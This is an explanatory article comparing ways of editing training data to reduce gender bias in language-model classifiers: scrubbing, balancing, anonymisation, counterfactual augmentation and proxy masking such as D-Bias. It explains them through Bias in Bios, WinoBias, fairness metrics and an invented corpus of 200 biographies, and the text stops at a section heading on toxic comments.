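# Debiasing by editing training data: scrubbing, balancing, anonymisation and counterfactual augmentation compared

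## What the four methods change and how bias is measured

Debiasing by editing training data means changing the texts a language model learns from, but not the model or its training procedure, to prevent the model from treating people differently by gender, race or another such characteristic. Researchers have mostly studied four edits: scrubbing, which deletes words that reveal the characteristic; balancing, which evens out the groups; anonymisation, which replaces names with placeholders; and counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of the texts with the gender words swapped. Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2018 to 2022 and used models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

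The four methods edit the data used for fine-tuning. A language model first learns language in general by pre-training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography. Each example has a text X, a label Y (the occupation) and a protected attribute Z, which is a characteristic, such as gender, that should not change how a system treats people. The model learns to predict Y from X. It is not given Z, but it can usually infer Z from X. If most of the nurses in the data are women, Z helps to predict Y, so training rewards the model for using it.

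Two kinds of word can reveal Z. An explicit marker, such as "she", "Mr" or a gendered first name, states the attribute directly. A proxy only correlates with it, as "children" does if women's biographies mention children more often than men's do. Researchers choose where to draw the line between the two. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga et al., 2019) counted first names, pronouns and titles as explicit and treated "husband" as a possible proxy, whereas *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) listed "husband" and "wife" among the gender-specific terms that scrubbing removes.

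*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) adopts a definition of gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment on the basis of gender. It separates allocational harm, an unjust distribution of opportunities and resources, from representational harm, such as a stereotyped or demeaning portrayal. A recruiting tool that overlooks female surgeons causes allocational harm. The survey, which covers 304 papers, also found that most research treats gender as binary. Nearly every experiment on the four methods does the same, with Z taking only the values F and M.

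A small imbalance in the fine-tuning data does not guarantee a small effect. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3, a fully open family of language models, through the stages of post-training. The models were given an occupation and a level of education and wrote stories about invented people who fit them. Every stage raised the odds that the person would be a woman, yet the fine-tuning texts contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the shift. Developers who only count gendered words will therefore not learn much about how a model will behave after training on them.

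### One biography, edited four ways

De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate their task with the biography of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. A shortened variant, without the opening sentence that names her occupation, might read: "She graduated from Lehigh University in 1998. Nancy has two children." Here the occupation Y is "nurse" and the gender Z is F. The explicit gender markers are "She" and "Nancy", and "children" is a proxy for gender.

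Scrubbing deletes explicit gender markers from every text. Balancing leaves the texts unchanged but makes women and men equally represented under each label, by discarding examples of the larger group (subsampling), repeating examples of the smaller one (oversampling), or changing how much weight each example carries in training. Anonymisation replaces the names of people, places and organisations with neutral placeholders but keeps pronouns. Counterfactual augmentation keeps each example and adds a copy with the same label but the other gender's markers.

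| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| No edit | She graduated from Lehigh University in 1998. Nancy has two children. |
| Scrubbing | graduated from Lehigh University in 1998. has two children. |
| Balancing by subsampling | The original text, or nothing: most nurses are women, so this biography may be among those that the developer discards. |
| Balancing by oversampling | The original text, alongside repeated biographies of male nurses. |
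| Anonymisation | She graduated from E1 E2 in 1998. E3 has two children. |
| Counterfactual augmentation | The original text, plus: He graduated from Lehigh University in 1998. James has two children. |

The anonymised version still begins with "She", so a model can detect the gender as easily as before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced both anonymisation and gender swapping for this purpose in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and used the placeholders mainly to prepare for the swap. If "John" has already become "E1", a program can change "his" to "her" without creating a mismatch with the name, and nobody has to choose a male name to replace "Nancy".

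None of the four methods removes the word "children", which can still reveal gender (Z). This is an obvious weakness for scrubbing, which works only to the extent that it hides Z. Balancing targets the association between Z and occupation (Y). Once half of the nurses are men, gender no longer helps a model predict the occupation. Counterfactual augmentation targets the same association, but through the words it swaps.

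### The two test tasks

For occupation prediction, researchers mostly use the Bias in Bios dataset, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and removed duplicates. That left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The occupations range from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The job title in the opening sentence is the label, and the model is given only the text after that sentence. They inferred gender from the pronouns, which works because people usually write such biographies in the third person.

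De-Arteaga and colleagues trained simple classifiers and a recurrent neural network on these texts. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained model with about 120 million parameters. More recently, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used a sample of 30,000 of the biographies, 46.1% of them about women, to compare 16 open instruction-following models. These models received the list of occupations in a prompt and were not fine-tuned.

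The second task is coreference resolution, finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The relevant part here is deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Systems commonly train on OntoNotes. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013) contains 2.9 million annotated words of news, broadcasts, telephone calls, web text and scripture in English, Chinese and Arabic. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021) reports that the English portion annotated for coreference has 3,493 documents and 1.6 million words. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the entities that OntoNotes texts refer to with a gendered pronoun are male, and that mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women.

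OntoNotes mentions too few women to test how well a system handles them, so Zhao and colleagues wrote a separate test, WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Each sentence has a male and a female version. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", "he" refers to the physician. In US labour statistics, 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women, so this sentence is pro-stereotypical, meaning that the right answer matches the stereotype. Changing "he" to "she" makes it anti-stereotypical. The right answer is still the physician, but a system that relies on stereotypes will tend to choose the secretary.

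That sentence belongs to what Zhao and colleagues call Type 1, where working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world (busy people hire help). In Type 2, the grammar is enough. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gives a Type 2 example from WinoBias: "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours." Here "him" must be the librarian, because English would require "himself" for the farmer. Type 2 should be easier for systems to resolve.

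The usual score is the F1 difference, which is a system's F1 on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus its F1 on the anti-stereotypical ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's links that are right) and recall (the share of the right links that it finds). For coreference, researchers average F1 over three standard ways of comparing clusters of mentions. Three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 had an average difference of 21.1 points. A system that does equally badly on both halves of the test also has a difference near zero, so Zhao and colleagues report the average F1 of the two halves as well. They caution that a small difference does not show that a system is free of bias, although a large one does show that it is biased.

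Marcuzzi and colleagues used accuracy instead of F1 on five open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The difference ranged from 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 29.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are well behind the best of 2026, but the test is clearly still hard enough for models a hundred times the size of RoBERTa. Its narrowness is a more serious limit. WinoBias is only in English, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that template sentences give precise control but lack the variety of natural language.

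### A corpus of 200 biographies

A small invented corpus lets the reader check each method's effect by hand. It contains biographies of 100 surgeons, 80 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women. Every man's biography contains "he" and every woman's contains "she". The word "children" appears in 10% of the men's biographies and 40% of the women's, in both occupations. The percentages are invented, but the word comes from a study by Orgad and colleagues, who found "children" among the 20 words that best predicted gender in biographies after they had scrubbed the explicit gender markers.

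| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 80 (8 with "children") | 20 (8 with "children") | 100 (16 with "children") |
| Nurses | 10 (1 with "children") | 90 (36 with "children") | 100 (37 with "children") |
| Total | 90 (9 with "children") | 110 (44 with "children") | 200 (53 with "children") |

Without reading a word, a model would put the chance that a biography belongs to a surgeon at 50%. The words change that estimate as follows:

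- P(surgeon | "she") = 20/110 = 18%
- P(surgeon | "he") = 80/90 = 89%
- P(surgeon | "children") = 16/53 = 30%
- P(surgeon | no "children") = 84/147 = 57%

When the data are this uneven, a severely biased model can easily have high accuracy. A model that used only the pronoun would label every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse. It would be right about 170 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 85%, but would mislabel every female surgeon and every male nurse.

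The word "children" shifts a model's prediction in the same direction as "she", but less strongly, and only because it is correlated with gender. Among the women, 8 of the 44 who mention children and 12 of the 66 who do not are surgeons, which is 18% in both groups. Among the men, the figure is 89% in both groups. The word therefore helps a model predict who is a surgeon only if the model does not already have the person's gender.

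### From errors to a bias score

An extrinsic metric measures bias in how a model performs its task. It needs the true labels, the model's outputs and the protected attribute, and nothing from inside the model. (Intrinsic metrics, which look for gender in the model's internal representations, can give a different verdict on the same model.)

The most common extrinsic metric is the TPR gap. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of people with a given label whom the model labels correctly. For a gender g and an occupation y, with Ŷ as the model's prediction:

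TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = g, Y = y)

Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

Suppose a classifier is given the full text of the 200 biographies and recognises 76 of the 80 male surgeons (95%) and 14 of the 20 female surgeons (70%). The TPR gap for surgeons is then −25 percentage points. If it also recognises 81 of the 90 female nurses (90%) and 7 of the 10 male nurses (70%), the gap for nurses is +20 points.

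De-Arteaga and colleagues chose this metric because a gap against the minority gender in an occupation reduces that gender's share further. Women are 20% of the surgeons in the corpus, but only 14 of the 90 surgeons the classifier recognises, or 16%. A recruiter who contacted only those 90 would start from a more male pool than the profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the under-represented gender's share shrinks in this way whenever that gender also has the lower TPR.

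The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a label to whom the model wrongly assigns it. The classifier mistakes 9 of the 90 female nurses (10%) and 3 of the 10 male nurses (30%) for surgeons, so the FPR gap for surgeons is −20 points. With only two occupations, this is the TPR gap for nurses with its sign reversed. With 28, the FPR gap adds separate information, because a misclassified nurse could receive any of 27 other labels. Orgad and colleagues also compute a gap in precision.

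Twenty-eight gaps are too many to compare across methods, so researchers combine them into one number, which depends on how they combine them. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute values, which for the classifier above gives 25 + 20 = 45 points. Recent work often takes the root mean square, as *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does with gaps in accuracy; here that would be about 23 points. Pooling all occupations is a poor choice because it can hide large gaps. The classifier correctly classifies about 86% of the women and 92% of the men, a difference of only 6 points, because women's advantage among nurses offsets most of their disadvantage among surgeons. Similar offsetting probably explains why *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall TPR gap of 6.05 for an unmodified Llama 3.1 model but a root mean square of 28.50 across occupations.

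Orgad and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. A strong positive value means that the model favours women in occupations where women are the majority and men where men are, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found in Bias in Bios. The correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so a debiasing method that cut every gap to a tenth would leave it unchanged while reducing their sum by 90%. The correlation also depends on the source of the shares of women. Orgad and colleagues took them from the training data for Bias in Bios and from US labour statistics for WinoBias. When they redid the Bias in Bios analysis with labour statistics, the relation between the correlation scores and the gender information inside the model changed so much that they judged the scores less reliable than the sums of the gaps.

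Orgad and colleagues measure the same gaps on WinoBias. They count a true positive when the system links the pronoun to the right occupation and a false positive when it links the pronoun to the other occupation. The TPR gap for "teacher" is the TPR on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the TPR on anti-stereotypical ones, so a positive gap means that the system favours the stereotype, not that it performs better for women.

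Three further metrics compare whole probability distributions. Write R for the model's output, the probabilities that it assigns to the labels.

- Independence requires that R be unrelated to Z. The classifier above calls 23 of the 110 women surgeons (21%) and 79 of the 90 men (88%), so it fails badly. A flawless classifier would fail too, with 18% and 89%, because the occupations themselves are so uneven.
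- Separation requires that R be unrelated to Z among people with the same true label. It takes in both the TPR gap and the FPR gap, and a flawless classifier satisfies it.
- Sufficiency requires that Y be unrelated to Z among people with the same R, so that a prediction is equally trustworthy for both genders. When the classifier says "surgeon", it is right about 14 of 23 women (61%) and 76 of 79 men (96%).

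Orgad and colleagues score each requirement by adding up how far the distribution for each gender lies from the distribution for everyone. For independence and separation they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can become infinite when an outcome never occurs in one of the two distributions, and some occupations are never predicted for one gender. For sufficiency they therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The three scores are on different scales, so a sufficiency score of 9 beside a separation score of 0.3 does not mean that sufficiency is the worse problem.

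An imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the groups differ in their occupations. For example, a classifier that recognises 90% of surgeons and mistakes 10% of nurses for surgeons, whatever their gender, satisfies separation. In a test set with 20 surgeons and 90 nurses among the women, and 80 surgeons and 10 nurses among the men, it would label 18 female surgeons and 9 female nurses as surgeons, along with 72 male surgeons and 1 male nurse. The label "surgeon" would then be right 67% of the time for women and 99% for men, which violates sufficiency. Orgad and colleagues avoid this conflict by subsampling the Bias in Bios test set until each occupation has as many women as men, which allows a debiasing method to improve all three scores at once. The conflict returns with real applicants for surgical posts, who are not evenly split between women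 and men.

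## Scrubbing: deleting the words that state gender

The original list of words to scrub was short. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name from each biography, along with "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", and left everything else in place. "Nancy lives with her husband Tom" would become "lives with husband Tom", and most readers would still guess that the subject is a woman. The code that Microsoft hosts for rebuilding the dataset stores each scrubbed biography beside the original, so later researchers can train on either.

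Later lists are mostly longer. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) added "miss", and Orgad and colleagues added "husband" and "wife". Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, added pairs of gendered words from earlier research on word embeddings. Saran and George, in *Bias Aware AI*, also tried replacing gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "actress" with "performer" and "daughter" with "child". Their simplest classifier then treated "performer" as a sign of a woman, with about a quarter of the weight that "actress" had carried. This is probably because acting was a more common career among the women in those biographies than among the men.

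Deletion also leaves broken sentences. This does not harm a classifier that ignores word order, but BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, is sensitive to sentence structure. Instead of deleting words for BERT, *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases* gave every subject the first name "Camille" and the pronouns and titles of a single gender, so that the model could not use these words to distinguish men from women. *TaCo* (2023) similarly replaced every first name with "Sam" and used a dictionary of substitutes for the other gender markers.

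### Three classifiers, with and without the markers

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict occupation, each once on the original biographies and once on the scrubbed ones. When they trained on scrubbed biographies, they scrubbed the test biographies too.

The bag-of-words classifier receives only which words a biography contains. The word-embedding classifier receives the average of the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. These embeddings came from earlier training on web text. The recurrent neural network uses the same kind of embeddings but processes the words in order and gives each one an attention weight that determines how much it contributes to the prediction.

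Scrubbing left accuracy roughly unchanged for all three. The TPR gaps shrank, although some occupations kept very large ones. The gaps also kept their pattern, with only a modest fall in the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women:

| Classifier | Correlation, original text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
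| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In later studies, scrubbing lowered accuracy slightly but left most of the gap in place. With their longer list, Prost and colleagues reduced the average TPR gap of a similar recurrent network from 9.1 to 7.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.4%. Orgad and colleagues found that scrubbing RoBERTa's data cut the sum of the gaps by about a sixth and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70, and lowered accuracy by one point.

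A separate test helps to explain why the benefit is modest. De-Arteaga and colleagues took classifiers trained on the original text, removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender markers, such as changing "she" to "he". The prediction changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Some of these changes revealed stereotyped errors. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models. But pronouns and titles alone decided only a small minority of predictions, so deleting them could not be expected to change many.

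The swap test shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's markers. A subject of the other gender might have written a different biography, and the test does not show what the classifier would predict from that one.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues use surgeons to show why the pattern of the gaps matters as well as their size. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test set. With the gender markers left in the text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. In a group of 10,000 surgeons with the same share of women, it would find about 6,063 of the 8,540 men and 796 of the 1,460 women, so women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

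Their theorem generalises this. Let π be women's share of an occupation, so that there are π / (1 − π) women for every man. Among the people whom the classifier recognises, the ratio becomes:

women per man = π / (1 − π) × TPR(women) / TPR(men)

If women have the lower TPR, the last fraction is below 1, so their share must fall. For surgeons, the ratio drops from 0.171 to 0.131. The algebra also holds for a majority group, but De-Arteaga and colleagues state the theorem for groups below 50%, because a fall in share worsens an existing imbalance only for those groups.

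The effect can also accumulate. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the smaller group's share kept shrinking. If the two TPRs for surgeons stayed fixed, the share of women would fall from 11.6% to 9.2% in a second round. Real professions also gain newcomers from outside the pool, so the simulation illustrates a tendency rather than providing a forecast.

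To judge whether such compounding is unjust, De-Arteaga and colleagues appeal to a principle from political philosophy that people should not harm others through actions that are informed by an earlier injustice and would compound it. On this view, if there are so few female surgeons because of past discrimination, the classifier adds to that wrong. Scrubbing does not settle the question, since the remaining gaps still tend to disadvantage the smaller group.

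### The argument that deletion brings equal treatment

The case for scrubbing resembles the case for blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a curtain and which made orchestras more diverse. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the general principle, "fairness through unawareness": a system counts as fair if it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues set out what would have to be true for this to produce equal TPRs. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

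1. The classifier's prediction depends only on the scrubbed text.
2. Within each occupation, scrubbed texts have the same distribution for women and men. Any given text is as common among female surgeons as among male surgeons.
3. Therefore any given prediction, including the correct one, is as common among female surgeons as among male surgeons, and the TPR gap is zero.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is true by construction if the developer scrubs the input as well as the training data. The second premise is empirical and can be tested. If it is true, then in a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, nobody could correctly guess a subject's gender from the scrubbed text more than half the time.

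To test this, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender and sampled 1,000 women's and 1,000 men's biographies from each, 42,000 in all. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. Because each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, neither classifier could have done this just by inferring the occupation. The biographies of women and men in the same occupation therefore differ even after scrubbing, so the second premise is false. These differences could come from how people describe themselves or from their specialisms. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains more generally that unawareness fails because other features redundantly encode the protected attribute.

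A classifier could have access to gender without using it, or use it without creating a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their recurrent network gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no TPR gap. The gaps themselves therefore have to be measured, and those measurements are stronger evidence against relying on scrubbing alone than access to gender is.

Later studies found at least as much gender information in scrubbed text. The last column of the table shows how accurately gender can be guessed without that information. The accuracy is 50% where women and men are equally numerous. For the full Bias in Bios dataset, *TaCo* reports 62% for a guess based only on occupation.

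| Study and method of predicting gender | Original text | Scrubbed text | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, bag of words | not measured | 65.5% | 50% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, recurrent network | not measured | 68.2% | 50% |
| Prost and colleagues, simple classifier on an occupation model's internal representations | 86% | 68% | 62% |
| *TaCo*, RoBERTa fine-tuned to predict gender | 99% | 90% | 62% |
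| Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, nine embedding models | 97–99.5% | 74.5–80% | 50% |

The 90% accuracy in *TaCo* stands out, probably because fine-tuning all of RoBERTa to predict gender lets it use combinations of words that simpler classifiers cannot. Some of the accuracy may also come from first names that were left in because they were missing from the list used to find them. Saran and George report that when Llama 2 explained its guesses about neutralised biographies, 21% of the explanations in their sample relied on leftover names. *What's in a Name?* (2019), a follow-up to the original study by largely the same team, suggested that scrubbing names and pronouns removes most of the information about race and gender. For gender, that is a fair conclusion about simple classifiers, but it looks too optimistic for a fine-tuned language model.

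The problem also occurs outside online biographies. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) gave every applicant to a medical residency programme a female name and pronouns. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy.

### When partial removal is enough

Scrubbing can do much more good than the Bias in Bios results suggest. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) trained models to score job applicants using FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs whose biographies come from Bias in Bios. The training scores were deliberately biased towards men over equally qualified women. The other CV fields didn't state gender, but models can infer it from the biographies. On the same data, *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025)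 found that models trained on the biased scores produced shortlists that were only 31% to 33% women.

FairCVdb also contains unbiased scores, which show which 100 candidates deserve to be in the top 100. With the original biographies, the models of Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys selected a larger share of the deserving men than of the deserving women, by 49 to 63 percentage points depending on the embedding model. With scrubbed biographies, the gap was 9 to 21 points, even though gender could still be predicted about three-quarters of the time. Scrubbing also helped more than adversarial training, which penalises a model for internal representations that reveal gender.

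Scrubbing probably has a larger effect in FairCVdb because the penalty there was attached to gender itself, so a model that identifies women less reliably cannot reproduce the penalty as well. In Bias in Bios, gender is correlated with the occupations the model has to predict, and the words left after scrubbing often indicate both. Real hiring data may contain both kinds of bias, and real CVs are messier than synthetic ones.

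The TPR gap compares women as a group with men as a group, so even a small gap can hide unequal treatment among women. For *Social Norm Bias* (2021), Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai trained occupation classifiers on biographies without names, titles or explicit gender markers. They scored each biography by how strongly its wording resembled that of women's biographies in general, and compared women with other women in the same occupation. In male-dominated occupations, the classifiers tended to favour women whose biographies read more like men's. This often persisted in classifiers with added fairness corrections.

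### Scrubbing the 200 biographies

In the invented corpus of 100 surgeons and 100 nurses, scrubbing deletes every "he" and "she", which were the strongest signal. The word "children" remains, and a biography that contains it still has a 30% chance of belonging to a surgeon, compared with 57% for one that doesn't.

A classifier that always picks the more likely occupation will now label everyone who mentions children as a nurse and everyone else as a surgeon. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only the pronoun.

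| | Original text, pronoun only | Scrubbed text, "children" only |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons recognised | 80 of 80 (100%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Female surgeons recognised | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| TPR gap for surgeons | −100 points | −30 points |
| Female nurses recognised | 90 of 90 (100%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Male nurses recognised | 0 of 10 (0%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| TPR gap for nurses | +100 points | +30 points |
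| Accuracy | 85% | 60.5% |

Both gaps shrink by 70% but keep their direction. The classifier still compounds the imbalance among surgeons, since women are 20% of the surgeons but only 14% (12 of 84) of those it recognises. Accuracy falls steeply because the tiny corpus offers no other clue to a person's job. Real biographies mention operations, patients and degrees, so scrubbing reduced accuracy only slightly in the actual experiments.

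The argument's second premise fails here because 40% of the female surgeons mention children and only 10% of the male ones do. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, guessing "woman" whenever a biography mentions children and "man" otherwise would be right 65% of the time. That happens to be close to the 65.5% that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured with real biographies.

Scrubbing also makes "children" useful to the model, since the word added nothing while the pronouns were present. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed something similar in their recurrent network. The words that best predicted gender in scrubbed biographies were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When they trained the occupation classifier without the gender markers, it gave more attention to "women" in every occupation than when trained with them, apparently as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

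### "Women's health", and "she" in use

The word "women" is hard to scrub because it often describes the job. Suppose a physician's biography contains the sentence "She runs a clinic for women's health." Scrubbing with the 2019 list leaves "runs a clinic for women's health". Here "women" refers to the patients, but according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it is also the best remaining clue that the physician is a woman.

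Neither choice is safe. If the word stays, a model may treat it as a stand-in for "she" and lean towards nursing. If the developer deletes it, the model loses evidence about a medical specialism, and mostly from women's biographies, which could lower the TPR of the very people whom scrubbing is supposed to protect. A dictionary cannot decide between these. The developer would have to train with and without the word and compare the TPR gaps. (Methods for finding and deleting proxies automatically face the same choice for thousands of words.)

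A different problem arises when a developer scrubs the training data but not the texts the model processes in use. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to a recurrent network trained on scrubbed ones, it placed much more attention on "she" than the network trained with the word did. A bag-of-words classifier trained without "she" ignores it, because the classifier has no weight for words outside its training vocabulary.

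They attribute this to the embeddings. Earlier training on web text had placed "she" near other words associated with women. To a network that has learned to respond to faint clues such as "mother", "she" is a similar word with a much stronger signal. They measured attention weights, not predictions, so the result does not show how many people would receive a different label. It does show that leaving a word out of the task data does not guarantee that the word will have no effect on the model.

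Modern language models start with far more prior knowledge than those embeddings did. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, without any fine-tuning, on biographies that lacked names and gendered pronouns. Each test inserted one of 470 first names and asked for the occupation. Feminine names tended to raise the true positive rate for dietitians (93% women), while masculine names tended to raise it for pastors (24% women). Fine-tuning such a model on scrubbed text would give it no examples to help it unlearn what it associates with a name.

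The obvious precaution is to scrub the text the model receives in use with the same program that scrubbed the training data. This is easy for pronouns and titles but harder for names. Every biography in Bias in Bios opens with the subject's name, so a program can identify the name and delete it. Ordinary CVs and reference letters follow no such pattern, and any name the program misses will reach a model that was never trained to ignore names.

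## Deleting proxies as well: how far removal can go

After scrubbing the explicit markers, a developer can also delete the proxies. Proxies depend on the data, so no standard list exists. In one analysis of nurses' biographies, "Vanderbilt" was among the words that best indicated a man, which would have been hard to guess in advance. The developer therefore needs a procedure for finding proxies.

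### Three ways to find proxies

One procedure trains a classifier to predict gender and inspects its weights. Orgad and colleagues did this because scrubbing had left so much gender information behind. A probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations) predicted gender with 90.7% accuracy for unscrubbed biographies and 68.8% for scrubbed ones, on a balanced test set where guessing would have given 50%.

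To find the source, they trained a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. They deleted the ten most heavily weighted words for each gender, retrained on what remained, and repeated this, because the model can rely on weaker proxies once the strong ones are gone. Besides "children", the words that predicted women included "families", "love" and "nurse", and those that predicted men included "chief", "computer", "software" and "sports".

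Many of these words reflect the different jobs that women and men hold, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the analysis on nurses alone. The wording still differed, with "midwife", "book" and "faculty" suggesting a woman and "emergency", "forces", "mental" and "president" suggesting a man. "Husband" headed the women's list in both analyses, although the original scrubbing should have removed it, so part of the leak was probably due to incomplete scrubbing. They gave no probe accuracy for the repeatedly scrubbed text, so their analysis identifies proxies but does not measure the benefit of deleting them.

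A second procedure counts how often words occur together. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and an identity word a appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, a) = log [ P(w, a) / (P(w) × P(a)) ]

They then normalised it:

nPMI(w, a) = PMI(w, a) / (−log P(w, a))

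The normalised score is −1 for words that never occur together, 0 for unrelated words, and 1 for words that always occur together.

In the invented corpus of 200 biographies, "children" and "she" appear together in 44 texts (22%), "children" appears in 53 (26.5%) and "she" in 110 (55%). With natural logarithms:

- PMI = ln [0.22 / (0.265 × 0.55)] = 0.41
- nPMI = 0.41 / 1.51 = 0.27

The nPMI of "children" with "he" is −0.31. Normalising helps with rare words, whose PMI can be high by chance. A word that occurred in only one woman's biography and no others would have a PMI of 0.60 with "she", higher than that of "children", but its nPMI would be only 0.11.

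The third procedure uses the model's own embeddings. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) used BERT to compute a vector for every word in the Bias in Bios vocabulary. They then searched for common words whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of "he" or "she", measured by cosine similarity. They kept the closest 75 and checked by hand that each was related to gender.

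These procedures will pick out different words. Embeddings reflect the pre-training text, so they are good at finding words related to the pronouns, such as "mother", but bad at finding words that happen to correlate with gender in a particular dataset, such as "Vanderbilt". PMI finds these dataset-specific words, but it scores each word separately and so misses words that reveal gender only in combination. Classifier weights take the other words into account, though a plain bag-of-words classifier also misses phrases.

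### D-Bias on biographies

Panda and colleagues used the nPMI scores in a debiasing method called D-Bias. It computes each word's nPMI with the male pronouns and with the female ones, and takes the higher of the two. If that score reaches a threshold, D-Bias replaces the word with a mask symbol throughout the fine-tuning data. It also masks the pronouns. BERT then trains on the masked text. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on validation data, so a threshold that masked more words might have reduced bias further but lowered accuracy.

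They compared D-Bias with ordinary scrubbing, with a variant that masks only the few strongest proxies in each biography, and with a control that masks 30% of words at random. The table gives the root mean square of the TPR gaps and the gaps' correlation with the share of women in each occupation.

| Fine-tuning text | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 86.0% | 0.145 | 0.82 |
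| Scrubbing | 85.9% | 0.103 | 0.72 |
| Strongest proxies in each biography | 85.9% | 0.105 | 0.72 |
| Random 30% of words | 85.4% | 0.110 | 0.74 |
| D-Bias | 84.4% | 0.088 | 0.73 |

D-Bias had the smallest gap, 39% below that of unmodified BERT, and it helped most where the gaps were widest. The gap for the occupation "model" fell from about 36 percentage points to 12, and the gap for "pastor" fell from about 21 to 9.5. But the remaining gaps correlated with the make-up of each occupation at least as strongly as they did with scrubbing.

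In the random control, masking words without regard to gender gave a gap of 0.110, almost as small as scrubbing did. The paper describes the starting data as already scrubbed of names and pronouns, but leaves unclear whether the control began from that version or from the full text. If it began from the scrubbed version, random masking did not narrow the gap any further. If it began from the full text, masking three words in ten narrowed the gap almost as much as scrubbing did, perhaps because a model trained with random words missing learns to rely on many words.

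D-Bias should be compared with scrubbing (0.103) on the first reading and with random masking (0.110) on the second. Choosing the right proxies then accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the total improvement from 0.145 to 0.088. This benefit is real, but much smaller than a comparison with unmodified BERT suggests. A stricter control would mask the same number of words as D-Bias, using words of similar frequency that are unrelated to gender.

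D-Bias lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 for random masking, which suggests that words associated with gender are unusually informative about occupation.

### D-Bias on toxic comments

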